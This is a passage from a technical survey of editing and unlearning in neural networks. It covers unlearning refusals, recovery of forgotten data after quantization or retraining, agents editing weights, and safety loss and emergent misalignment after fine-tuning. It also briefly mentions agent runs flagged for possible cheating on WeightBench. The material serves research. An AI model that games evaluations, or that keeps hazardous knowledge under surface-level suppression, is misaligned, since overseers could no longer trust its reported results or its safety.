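Yu and colleagues tested whether the divergence appears in short runs on real language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, the TOFU facts, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three kept their order. They then trained the models to unlearn the refusals for one pass through the data, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

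The table shows some of the results for gradient ascent. The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of a refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting. GSM8K is a test of school math problems, and its columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Position of the refusal stage | Forget score, Llama 1B | Forget score, Llama 8B | Forget score, Qwen 14B | GSM8K, Llama 13B | GSM8K, Qwen 14B |
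|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 | +12.1 | +5.9 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 | +19.3 | −7.5 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 | +18.7 | −22.5 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.9 | +36.2 | +0.7 |

The same procedure had very different effects depending on the order. The changes differ by more than 20 points in both GSM8K columns, and one order made Qwen 14B more likely to refuse.

Leaving out the refusal stage gives the same three stages in the same order in all four cases, so the four models share one retrained reference, which makes the design stronger than it first appears. The table alone doesn't prove that the models missed this reference, because they started in different places and would have to change by different amounts to reach the same endpoint. Better evidence comes from Llama 1B and Llama 8B, where two models with nearly identical predictions on the forgotten and retained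 prompts diverged within a few steps. Yu and colleagues didn't measure which order ended closest to the retrained model.

Unlearning was slowest when it came straight after learning. The last position had the lowest forget score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions used SimNPO. One possible reason, based on the scalar example, is that a model that has just fitted the forget set has a small gradient there and so hardly moves at first. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models that began with the same predictions still separated.

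The order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer made another less likely. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.2 3B learned a refusal and two wordings of an unwanted answer, in each of the six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. That wording became less likely in all six orders, but the other did so only in the two where the model had learned the targeted wording first.

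Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: it doesn't use the training history, it achieves retrain equivalence, and it uses only forget-set gradients. For NPO and SimNPO, this conclusion is based on the experiments because the theorem doesn't cover them. They exempt methods that use the retain set, methods that alter the original training to make later removal easier, and certified methods, which make stronger assumptions to get a formal guarantee.

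### Using the retain set's Hessian

In the model that stores an average, the missing information was how strongly the remaining numbers hold the weight in place. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures this. Let $L_R$ and $L_F$ be the losses on the retain and forget sets. At the end of training on both, their gradients cancel, so $\nabla L_R=-\nabla L_F$. One step of Newton's method on $L_R$ then gives

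$$\theta_r\approx\theta+H_R^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta),$$

where $H_R$ is the Hessian of $L_R$. In the example with ten numbers and squared errors, the forget gradient is $2(5-9)=-8$ and $H_R=18$, so the weight moves from 5 to 4.56. With 100 numbers, $H_R=198$ and it moves to 4.96. Both results are exact because the loss is quadratic.

Influence functions, a standard tool for estimating how one training example affects a model, use nearly the same formula but with the Hessian of all the data. With ten numbers, this gives 4.6 instead of 4.56.

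Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result from another starting point in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*. They derive the direction that most quickly brings a model's outputs closer to the retrained model's. This direction combines ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set, and a matrix that contains $H_R^{-1}$. Gradient ascent alone includes only the first of these.

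The update requires inverting the Hessian of the retain loss, which is very ill-conditioned. Suppose that along some direction the forget gradient is 0.001 and the curvature of the retain loss is 0.000001. The step is then 1,000, and a 1% error in the gradient changes it by 10. The retain data hardly constrains the weights along such a flat direction, so their retrained values there depend mostly on where training started, which can't be recovered from the Hessian.

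McKinney and colleagues note that their Hessian is often close to singular, and they apply the usual remedy, damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$. This is equivalent to penalizing the squared size of the weight change, so it is Tikhonov regularization again. In a direction with curvature $h$, damping keeps a share $h/(h+\lambda)$ of the computed step. With $\lambda=0.01$, that share is 0.01% here, so the step of 1,000 becomes about 0.1. If the undamped step was right, nearly all of the forgotten data's influence in that direction remains.

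Damping only partly solves the problem. According to *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026), it typically keeps the condition number below $10^8$, so a relative error can still grow by a factor of up to 100 million. *GUARD* (2025) reports that the Hessian of a large language model often has negative eigenvalues. Newton's method can then step in the wrong direction, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to make every eigenvalue of the damped Hessian positive. A negative eigenvalue also means the model isn't at a minimum, so the derivation no longer strictly applies.

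Since a Hessian has as many rows as the model has weights, nobody can store one for a large model. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) reports that estimates from random samples can be unreliable in deep learning, while a structured approximation has worked on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. McKinney and colleagues use approximations of the structured kind. For each weight matrix, they replace the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, assuming that the incoming keys are independent of the gradients at the matrix's output. Apart from damping, the step is proportional to

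$$S^{-1}\,G\,A^{-1},$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the forget loss, $S$ is the average of the outer products of the output gradients, and $A$ is the average of $kk^\top$. This $A$ is the key covariance $C$ divided by the number of keys, so the $C^{-1}$ in ROME's formula is also one half of an approximate inverse Hessian. The other half, $S^{-1}$, protects outputs to which the model's predictions are sensitive. It can make a difference here because no target value fixes the layer's output, as one does in an exact edit.

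They tested the method, K-FADE, by making Llama 2 7B unlearn 10% of the authors it had learned about through fine-tuning. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models on the forgotten questions, so a value near 1 means the test found no difference. The last two columns show how closely the answers match the wording of the training answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Retained authors | Forgotten authors |
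|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0000000000000002 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

By the benchmark's main measure, one K-FADE step came much closer to retraining than the local methods did. But retrain equivalence must hold on every input, and K-FADE's match on the retained authors was only 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. When asked about Hina Ameen's genre, a K-FADE model repeated garbled versions of her name, although the statistical test hardly distinguished it from the retrained model. McKinney and colleagues also chose the reported step size partly by its forget quality. Measuring forget quality requires the retrained model, and a developer who had that model wouldn't need to unlearn anything.

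### Unlearning by ridge regression

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, use the retain set without computing a Hessian of the loss. They add a matrix $P$ to the second feed-forward matrix in a few layers and choose it to minimize

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Pk_i\|^2+\frac{\beta}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\|Pk'_j-d_j\|^2+\mu\|P\|_F^2 ,$$

where the $k_i$ are $n$ keys from the retain set, the $k'_j$ are $s$ keys from the forget set, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ are positive weights. This is MEMIT's ridge problem with an extra penalty on size, so it has a unique solution in closed form. The target $d_j$ states how the layer's output for the forget key $k'_j$ should move. To remove memorized text, GROM pushes the output away from the next memorized token, and pushes harder for tokens that are typical of the forget set and rare in the retain set.

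GROM is outside the scope of Yu and colleagues' theorem because it uses retain data, and it doesn't have gradient ascent's instability. If two models with different training histories had the same keys and targets, GROM would add the same $P$ to both, so the difference between their weights would not change. But retrain equivalence could require that difference to shrink. Nothing in the ridge problem would make it shrink, because the developer chooses the targets $d_j$ and the formula doesn't use the retrained model. GROM therefore solves a well-posed problem, but it is a different problem from matching the retrained model.

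Its results can still be close to the retrained model's. The MUSE benchmark has two forget sets, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. In the table, "copied" measures how much of the forget set's text the model reproduces, "forgotten" measures how well it answers questions about that text, and "retained" measures how well it answers questions about the retain set.

| | News: copied | News: forgotten | News: retained | Books: copied | Books: forgotten | Books: retained |
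|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| GROM | 15.7 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 36.9 | 65.6 |

On the books, GROM is fairly close to the retrained model, while SimNPO removes too much knowledge. The retain set for the books is a fan encyclopedia, so a model trained without the novels should still be able to answer some questions about Harry Potter. On the news articles, GROM loses half of the knowledge it should retain. GROM took about 20 seconds on each dataset, compared with 36 and 54 minutes for SimNPO.

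Summary scores in this field are often higher for methods that forget more than the retrained model does. When Batorski and colleagues removed 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, GROM scored 0.79 overall and the retrained model scored 0.71. If the score measured equivalence to the retrained model, no method could score higher than that model.

The closed form also lets a developer compute exactly how much each forgotten example contributed to $P$, without solving the problem again. Batorski and colleagues propose using these contributions to audit deletion requests. However, each contribution measures an example's effect on the correction, and someone requesting deletion is more likely to care about the example's effect on the original training.

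### Forgotten text that returns after rounding

Developers often quantize a model before using it, rounding its weights to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.023 to 0.021 and the rounding step is 0.01, both values round to 0.02, so quantization erases the correction.

Batorski and colleagues measured how much forgotten text models copied before and after rounding:

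| | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 45.8 | 99.6 | 94.5 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 38.7 | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| GROM | 15.7 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

After SimNPO, the model copied none of the novels' text by this measure, but rounding the weights was enough to bring back most of the copying. Rounding doesn't require the forgotten text, so the weights must still have contained it.

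*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes such results to the small weight changes that many methods make to protect the rest of the model. In its tests, 8-bit rounding, which has finer steps, mostly gave results closer to those at full precision. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts how many weights a method moves by at least half a rounding step, and concentrates the changes in a few layers so that more of them survive rounding. The half-step threshold is only a rough guide, because a smaller change can still push a weight across a nearby rounding boundary.

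The size of the changes may not be the only cause. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights in a flat region, where rounding errors have little effect on the loss. It perturbs only about 0.1% of the parameters and reports less recovery at 4 bits.

Other methods also resist rounding to some degree. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat less useful. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the news scores from 1.1 to 5.8 for copied text and from 19.4 to 28.8 for forgotten facts, but raised neither score for the books.

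A large enough weight change will survive rounding whether it deletes a memory or only blocks its use. GROM's stable scores therefore don't establish that it removes the content instead of hiding it, although Batorski and colleagues take them as evidence that it does.

### Forgotten facts that return after more training

Further training is a harder test, but its results are easy to misread. In Xu, Yue and colleagues' *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77%. This recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was still there, because a model that had never seen the data would also learn from it.

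*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same further training to the unlearned model and to a model trained only on the retain set. If the unlearned model consistently recovers the material it was meant to forget faster, it has probably kept some of that material. Final accuracy after unlimited retraining is little evidence of whether it has.

Training on unrelated text is a more informative test for the same reason. McKinney and colleagues used K-FADE and two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, to lower a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 64% to about 30%, close to guessing. After 200 more training steps, nearly all the original performance had returned. Training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore it for RMU and ELM. K-FADE resisted training on Wikipedia better, but it did not resist training on related biology papers.

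The clearest case is in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), where Yoon, Hong and colleagues made Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors and then trained it on one of two harmless datasets. The first had other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, and mentioned the forgotten names in its questions. The second asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions, and contained none of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first dataset restored none of the names, while training on the second restored some within a few updates. According to Fazel and colleagues, a model retrained without the authors recovers no names under such training, so the names must have come from the unlearned model.

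The unlearning seems to have mostly taught the model not to answer questions of that form. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning reduced the recovery. It also made forgetting faster and less damaging to the rest of the model.

Fazel and colleagues studied the same effect in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and other entities as vectors and score possible facts about them. These facts predict one another, so even a model retrained without the deleted facts can infer some of them. They therefore gave the retrained model the same new training and counted only how much more the unlearned model recovered. A model unlearned with one method, GraphDPO, at first ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the retrained model did, but the new training restored about as much as GraphDPO had removed.

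This happened because deleted and retained facts share vectors. To make such a model forget whom Grete Stern married, a developer moves her vector, which also distorts the model's predictions about her birthplace. When later training corrects the birthplace, it moves the vector back and restores the deleted fact about her marriage.

In a linear approximation, this repair is a ridge problem of its own. Along a direction with singular value $\sigma_i$ in the new training data, the share of the unlearning that survives is

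$$1-\varphi_i=\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda},$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the ridge filter factor and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the new training gets longer. Unlearning lasts in directions that later training hardly uses. K-FADE's results fit this, since the inverse Hessian favors directions that matter little for its retain data. That data included Wikipedia text, and it was further training on Wikipedia text that K-FADE resisted best. Fazel and colleagues built the predicted repair into their own unlearning method, which reduced the recovery by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest existing method for such graphs, though it didn't eliminate it.

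Most of these results show suppression, meaning that the model stops producing the material but still contains it. Xu and colleagues also found that repeated unlearning requests could make a model fail on nearly everything and that brief retraining could then restore it, so even such a collapse doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. They found only one apparent case of lasting removal without wider damage. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining a model's internal representations as well as its outputs.

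Whether suppression is enough depends on why the developer is unlearning. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest that it may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, whereas data protection law may require actual removal. A company that keeps control of its model can also easily reapply the suppression after further training, though this doesn't help once other people have the weights. McKinney and colleagues added the original K-FADE weight change to models that had been trained further, and this restored much of the forgetting, even in a model retrained on part of the forget set.

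## Correcting a behavior by fine-tuning or direct repair

An edit to a fact about Grete Stern has a single key, but many failures have no single key because they affect a whole class of inputs and involve many layers. The engineer then has to work with the full forward map, which is nonlinear, so no formula gives the weight change. Many weight changes would still work, and the one the engineer gets often depends on how the search runs, such as where training starts and when it stops.

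### A physics model that overreacts to one photon

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, found such a failure in OmniLearned and repaired it in three ways. OmniLearned is a transformer trained on more than a billion jets, the narrow sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce, and physicists can use it to pick out the rare jets that come from W bosons. With the threshold set to accept 80% of W jets, adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum cut the share accepted to 54%. In a simulated sample where 25% of the jets came from W bosons, adding the photon led to an estimated share of only 12%.

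Physicists want such a classifier to be infrared safe, meaning that the effect of an added particle vanishes as the particle's energy goes to zero. OmniLearned's response instead jumps up when an added photon's momentum falls below about 0.85 GeV. That is the momentum of the softest photons in JetClass, one of its seven training datasets. In JetClass-II, another of the seven, 71% of jets contain at least one neutral particle too soft to appear in JetClass.

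OmniLearned also learned to predict which dataset a jet comes from, and a very soft neutral particle strongly indicates the source. Adding a 0.3 GeV photon to a JetClass jet lowered the model's probability for JetClass from 99% to 1.5%. An earlier model trained only on JetClass didn't have this sensitivity, which supports the explanation.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared the model's attention heads to find where it picks up the photon. One head in the last shared block gave the added photon 57% of its attention on average, while no other head in the shared blocks gave it more than 5%. Resetting that head's output to its value without the photon removed 58% of the change in the W score. Two other heads accounted for 19% and 17% of the change.

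### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to delete all neutral particles below the JetClass thresholds before a jet enters the model. This removes 99% of the flaw without changing any weights. It also defines the correct output for every jet, which most edits do not, and an engineer can compute that output by running the unchanged model on the filtered jet.

The first weight repair was fine-tuning, with the loss

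$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{hold}}+30\,\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}+10\,\mathcal L_{\text{phys}} .$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{hold}}$ penalizes changes to the model's predictions on unmodified jets, and $\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}$ mainly penalizes any response to an added soft particle. $\mathcal L_{\text{phys}}$ preserves the model's response to real physical differences, such as a wider jet. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained only low-rank changes to the attention modules and to a small network that feeds them. The resulting model kept 90% of its original response to physical changes, compared with 42% when they trained the whole body and classifier. Limiting which weights could change therefore acted as a regularizer in addition to the penalties.

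The second repair used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a layer's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognizable feature. At the main head, one feature was active for every soft neutral particle in the test but for only 0.8% of the real neutral particles in JetClass. If $u$ is the feature's unit direction and $W_K$ the matrix that the head uses to decide which particles to attend to, the repair is

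$$W_K\ \to\ W_K(I-uu^\top).$$

This is a rank-one change that stops the head from responding to $u$. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues made one such change in each of the three heads.

The weight change is less selective than the feature it was based on. The feature is inactive for nearly all real JetClass particles, but the new matrix discards the component along $u$ in every particle's vector. This may be why the model's response to physical changes fell to 78%. Removing only half of each direction kept the response at 87% but left 30% of the flaw instead of 11%.

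For the third repair, language-model agents edited the weights directly, a practice called weight-space programming. Each agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, received the weights, the code and some practice jets. It could not compute gradients and could query an evaluation tool at most 50 times. In the main version, it could also look up the correct outputs. Most agents used a few units in an early feed-forward block to detect soft neutral particles and hide them from the attention heads. None of the edits worked mainly by changing the head that the diagnosis had identified, so here too an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the behavior seems to arise.

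These results are for the smallest model, and the agents' results are medians of three runs. The last column shows how much the photon shifts the output of a new jet-mass predictor trained on the repaired model.

| Repair | Parameters changed | W efficiency with photon | Flaw remaining | Response to physical changes | Shift in predicted mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54% | 100% | 100% | 10.6 GeV |
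| Fine-tuning | 63,240 | 79% | 6% | 90% | 5.0 GeV |
| Sparse autoencoders | 1,533 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 1.1 GeV |
| Agents | 10,122 | 79% | 5% | 101% | 1.1 GeV |

All three repairs restored nearly the full efficiency, and none changed the accuracy on unmodified jets by more than 0.06 percentage points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, which was done without the correct outputs. Its loss also penalized responses to particles with up to 1% of the jet's momentum, or 5 to 10 GeV in jets of 500 to 1,000 GeV. That is far above the threshold where the flaw begins, so the loss trained the model to suppress a legitimate response, and the effect of an 8 GeV photon on the W score fell from 1.4 to 0.55.

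The penalties $\mathcal L_{\text{phys}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}$ could also conflict. One of the physical changes in $\mathcal L_{\text{phys}}$ makes a jet's particles softer, which can push some below the JetClass threshold. The original response then includes the flaw, so $\mathcal L_{\text{phys}}$ preserves part of what $\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}$ is supposed to remove, and no weights can satisfy both exactly.

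### Did the repairs carry over to other tasks?

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues built all three repairs using only the classifier's outputs, but other parts of OmniLearned share the same body. The model can select nine kinds of jet besides the ordinary background, and the soft photon had cut its efficiency for these to between 12% and 61%. Every repair raised all nine to at least 74%. A 3 GeV photon, which is above the threshold, shifts the new mass predictor's output by 2.0 GeV. The soft photon shifted it by less than that after the autoencoder and agent repairs, but about half of the soft photon's original effect remained after fine-tuning.

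The ranking differed in the larger models, where the flaw involves more heads. The autoencoder repair left 35% of the flaw in the medium model and 58% in the large one, where W efficiency reached only 70%. Fine-tuning reduced the shift in predicted mass in both models to about the level of the 3 GeV photon.

OmniLearned also has a part that generates jets. Two of three agent runs on the medium model and one of three on the large one repaired the classifiers but left the generator fully sensitive to soft photons. Fine-tuning fixed the generator at all three model sizes. Testing only the classifiers would have missed this difference. Every repaired model still had some response to soft particles, so none is strictly infrared safe.

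### Same instructions, different repairs

The agents' results varied a lot between runs. On the smallest model, three runs with identical instructions changed between 142 and about 10,000 parameters. Their remaining error, measured as the distance from the correct outputs divided by the original model's distance, ranged from 8% to 23%. Fine-tuning varied less, with three runs using different random seeds leaving 6.1% of the error, give or take 0.2 percentage points.

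The 142-parameter edit did almost as well as the 10,122-parameter one, leaving 6% of the flaw rather than 5%. Each run could submit three edits, and the reported one is the best of them on the test jets, so a typical edit is probably somewhat worse.

Agents left less error when they had more information about the target. The median remaining error was 33% for agents that knew only the flaw, 12% for those that could look up the correct outputs, and 8% for those that also had the thresholds and the deletion rule.

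In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) collected more than 2,600 agent edits to image classifiers. In a typical task, the agent had to move one bird species to another class using five example images. They scored each edit by its success rate minus the rate of unwanted changes. Scores for edits to the same network had a standard deviation of 0.17, while the average score barely differed between networks trained from different random seeds. Some of the spread within each network may come from differences between the requests.

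Although the agents were free to change any weight, they nearly always changed the final layer, and Opus's changes to it were almost exactly rank one:

$$\Delta\approx\beta\,(e_t-e_y)\,d^\top .$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_y$ select the rows for the new and old class, $\beta$ is the size of the edit, and $d$ contains the features that best distinguish the images to be moved from the others. The edit has the same form, $ru^\top$, as the closed-form solutions for a single fact.

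Ropinski and Kranz also tried to make networks easier to edit by simulating such edits during training and penalizing their side effects. This raised the average score from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.63 to 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra. On the bird images, Opus's edits to one type of network were about a fifth as large after this preparation. We would expect this if the training had moved the features of different species further apart, since nearly parallel keys require large weight changes. Preparation improves the forward map, whereas regularization only limits the damage from inverting a bad one. The edits still lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

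Language models are harder for agents to repair. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarizes an early success by Takehi and colleagues, in which an agent raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Ahmed warns that an agent may find such an edit by trial and error without understanding the weights.

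*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) therefore strictly limited how often agents could run the model they were editing. On 13 repair tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 out of 1, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the nine it attempted. When repairing a language model, no agent came close to matching a fix fitted with gradients. These scores are lower bounds, because runs that the automatic audit flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them.

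Marasini and colleagues also gave agents a mix of difficult requests and requests the researchers considered impossible. Three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 at distinguishing the two, about the same as guessing, so they couldn't reliably tell whether a solution existed. However, the researchers called a request impossible if it required knowledge that the model being edited had never learned, under a tight limit on the size of the edit. ROME can insert individual facts that a model never learned, so such requests aren't impossible in general.

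### How fine-tuning can bend into protected directions

Fine-tuning can also damage behavior unrelated to the training examples. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on 100 school math problems and then sent them harmful requests. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for a Qwen model and from 1.11 to 1.38 for a Llama model.

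One possible defense is to remove from each training step any component along the directions that matter for safety. The remaining directions in a whole network are safe only to first order, unlike the null space in a single layer, and Springer and colleagues argue that training can curve away from them.

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how quickly the model's safe behavior changes with its weights, so that a small weight change $\delta$ damages this behavior by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues. The argument has three conditions:

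1. Only a few directions are sensitive, and the other eigenvalues of $F$ are negligible.
2. The initial gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions, so $Pg\approx 0$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them: $\|F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\|\ge\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$.

With very small steps, training follows $d\theta/dt=-g(\theta)$, and a Taylor expansion gives

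$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does, so movement into them grows as $t^2$. The damage is quadratic in that movement, so it grows as $t^4$ and is about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly.

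A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 0 and the fine-tuning loss is $-x-2xy$. At first only $x$ moves, so $x\approx t$. As $x$ grows, the gradient gets a component along $y$, so $y\approx t^2$. If the damage to safe behavior is $y^2/2$, it is then about $t^4/2$, which matches the formula for $\gamma=2$.

The argument assumes that the original model is already optimal for the safety behavior, that the functions are smooth, and that training is short, but these assumptions aren't enough. Suppose the damage in the example is instead $(y-x^2)^2/2$. At the starting point, $F$ is the same and all three conditions still hold with $\gamma=2$. The damage is zero everywhere on the curve $y=x^2$, and training nearly follows that curve, so the damage is only about $t^8/2$. At $t=0.1$, this is $5\times10^{-9}$, compared with $5\times10^{-5}$ from the formula.

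The proof doesn't cover this case because its bound on the damage has an error term proportional to the cube of the distance moved. This term is of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. The three conditions therefore explain how damage can arise after a perpendicular start, but they don't make it inevitable, contrary to Springer and colleagues' claim.

Their experiments don't settle the matter either. They confirmed that a few directions dominate $F$, and scored how much each final weight change overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but with low-rank fine-tuning it didn't track the harm clearly. They didn't measure the curvature term, which takes a lot of computation, so a large overlap could also come from a gradient that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start.

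### Stopping early

Fine-tuning has a built-in regularizer even when its loss contains no penalty. In the linearized problem $J\delta=r$, gradient descent on the squared error from $\delta=0$ is again Landweber iteration, and each step adds a multiple of $J^\top(r-J\delta)$. It never moves into the null space of $J$, so if an exact solution exists, it converges to the smallest one. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, it has completed a share

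$$\varphi_i=1-(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^T$$

of that solution along the direction with singular value $\sigma_i$. If $\eta=0.5$, ten steps complete 99.9% of the solution where $\sigma_i^2=1$, but only 4.9% where $\sigma_i^2=0.01$. After 1,000 steps, the second figure is 99.3%.

Stopping early thus keeps the strong directions and leaves out most of the weak ones. This is a theorem for linear problems but only an analogy for a language model. The analogy suggests that early stopping will help if the intended change uses stronger directions than the side effects, and fail if both use the same directions.

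Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested early stopping on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They did two training runs. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, gave significantly worse answers than their copies in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

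For each of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein identified the last checkpoint without a significant difference. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five runs. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected model, had learned 93% after 8 of 40 steps, before any significant misalignment appeared.

However, a difference may exist even if it isn't statistically significant, and the same test was used both to select the checkpoints and to judge them safe. A run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base passed at step 36, but its score on a test of truthfulness was significantly worse by then. The last acceptable checkpoint on the truthfulness test was at step 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the task.

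The training data also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. They attribute the difference to the overlap between bad medical advice and the test's questions about safety and harm. This fits the case in which the task and the side effects share directions, though nobody has measured those directions.

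Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are less optimistic about finding a better path through training. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, but none gave clearly better alignment at a similar loss. The two studies are compatible if a model's skill levels off while its loss is still falling. In that case, stopping early sacrifices little skill, but it reduces misalignment only because the model learns less from the harmful data.

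The evidence that misalignment might be easy to reverse is sensitive to accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment, and 40 safe examples at first seemed enough to remove it. The model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again.

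Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiments cover one model and mainly one topic, and they cast more doubt on the speed and durability of the repair than on the misalignment itself. An engineer who fine-tunes on corrected examples faces the same problem, because the model also learns features like length from the examples, and a change in those features can look like a successful correction.

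## Which guarantees an edit can carry

A corrected model that passes its tests may still fail on prompts nobody tried, so some methods provide a mathematical guarantee. The simplest, which every exact closed-form edit provides, is that the layer returns $v$ when it receives $k$. This guarantee covers only a vector inside the network, so the generated text can still be wrong. Null-space editing is also meant to preserve the layer's outputs on the sampled keys, but the estimated null space is inexact, so the edit still changes those outputs somewhat. Stronger guarantees apply to the network's final output or to all of its weights.

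### Listed inputs

An engineer can list some inputs and set linear conditions on the network's output for each, such as requiring the score for "squirrel" to be higher than every other score. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) looks for the smallest change to one layer that meets all the conditions. For an ordinary network this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

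The difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions between layers. A common one, ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron is either on or off. If the pattern of active neurons stayed the same, the output would be a linear function of one layer's weights. But changing the weights can switch neurons on or off, and each pattern has its own linear function. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a yes-or-no variable for each affected neuron on each sample input. Repairing the first layer of a toy network with two hidden layers of three neurons takes 1,200 variables for 200 samples. Repairing the last layer takes none, because no ReLU follows it.

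Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by changing the architecture. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original. The first copy keeps its weights and determines which neurons are on. The second copy uses this pattern to compute the output, and only its weights change. If $J_x$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to one layer of the second copy, then

$$N'(x)=N(x)+J_x\delta$$

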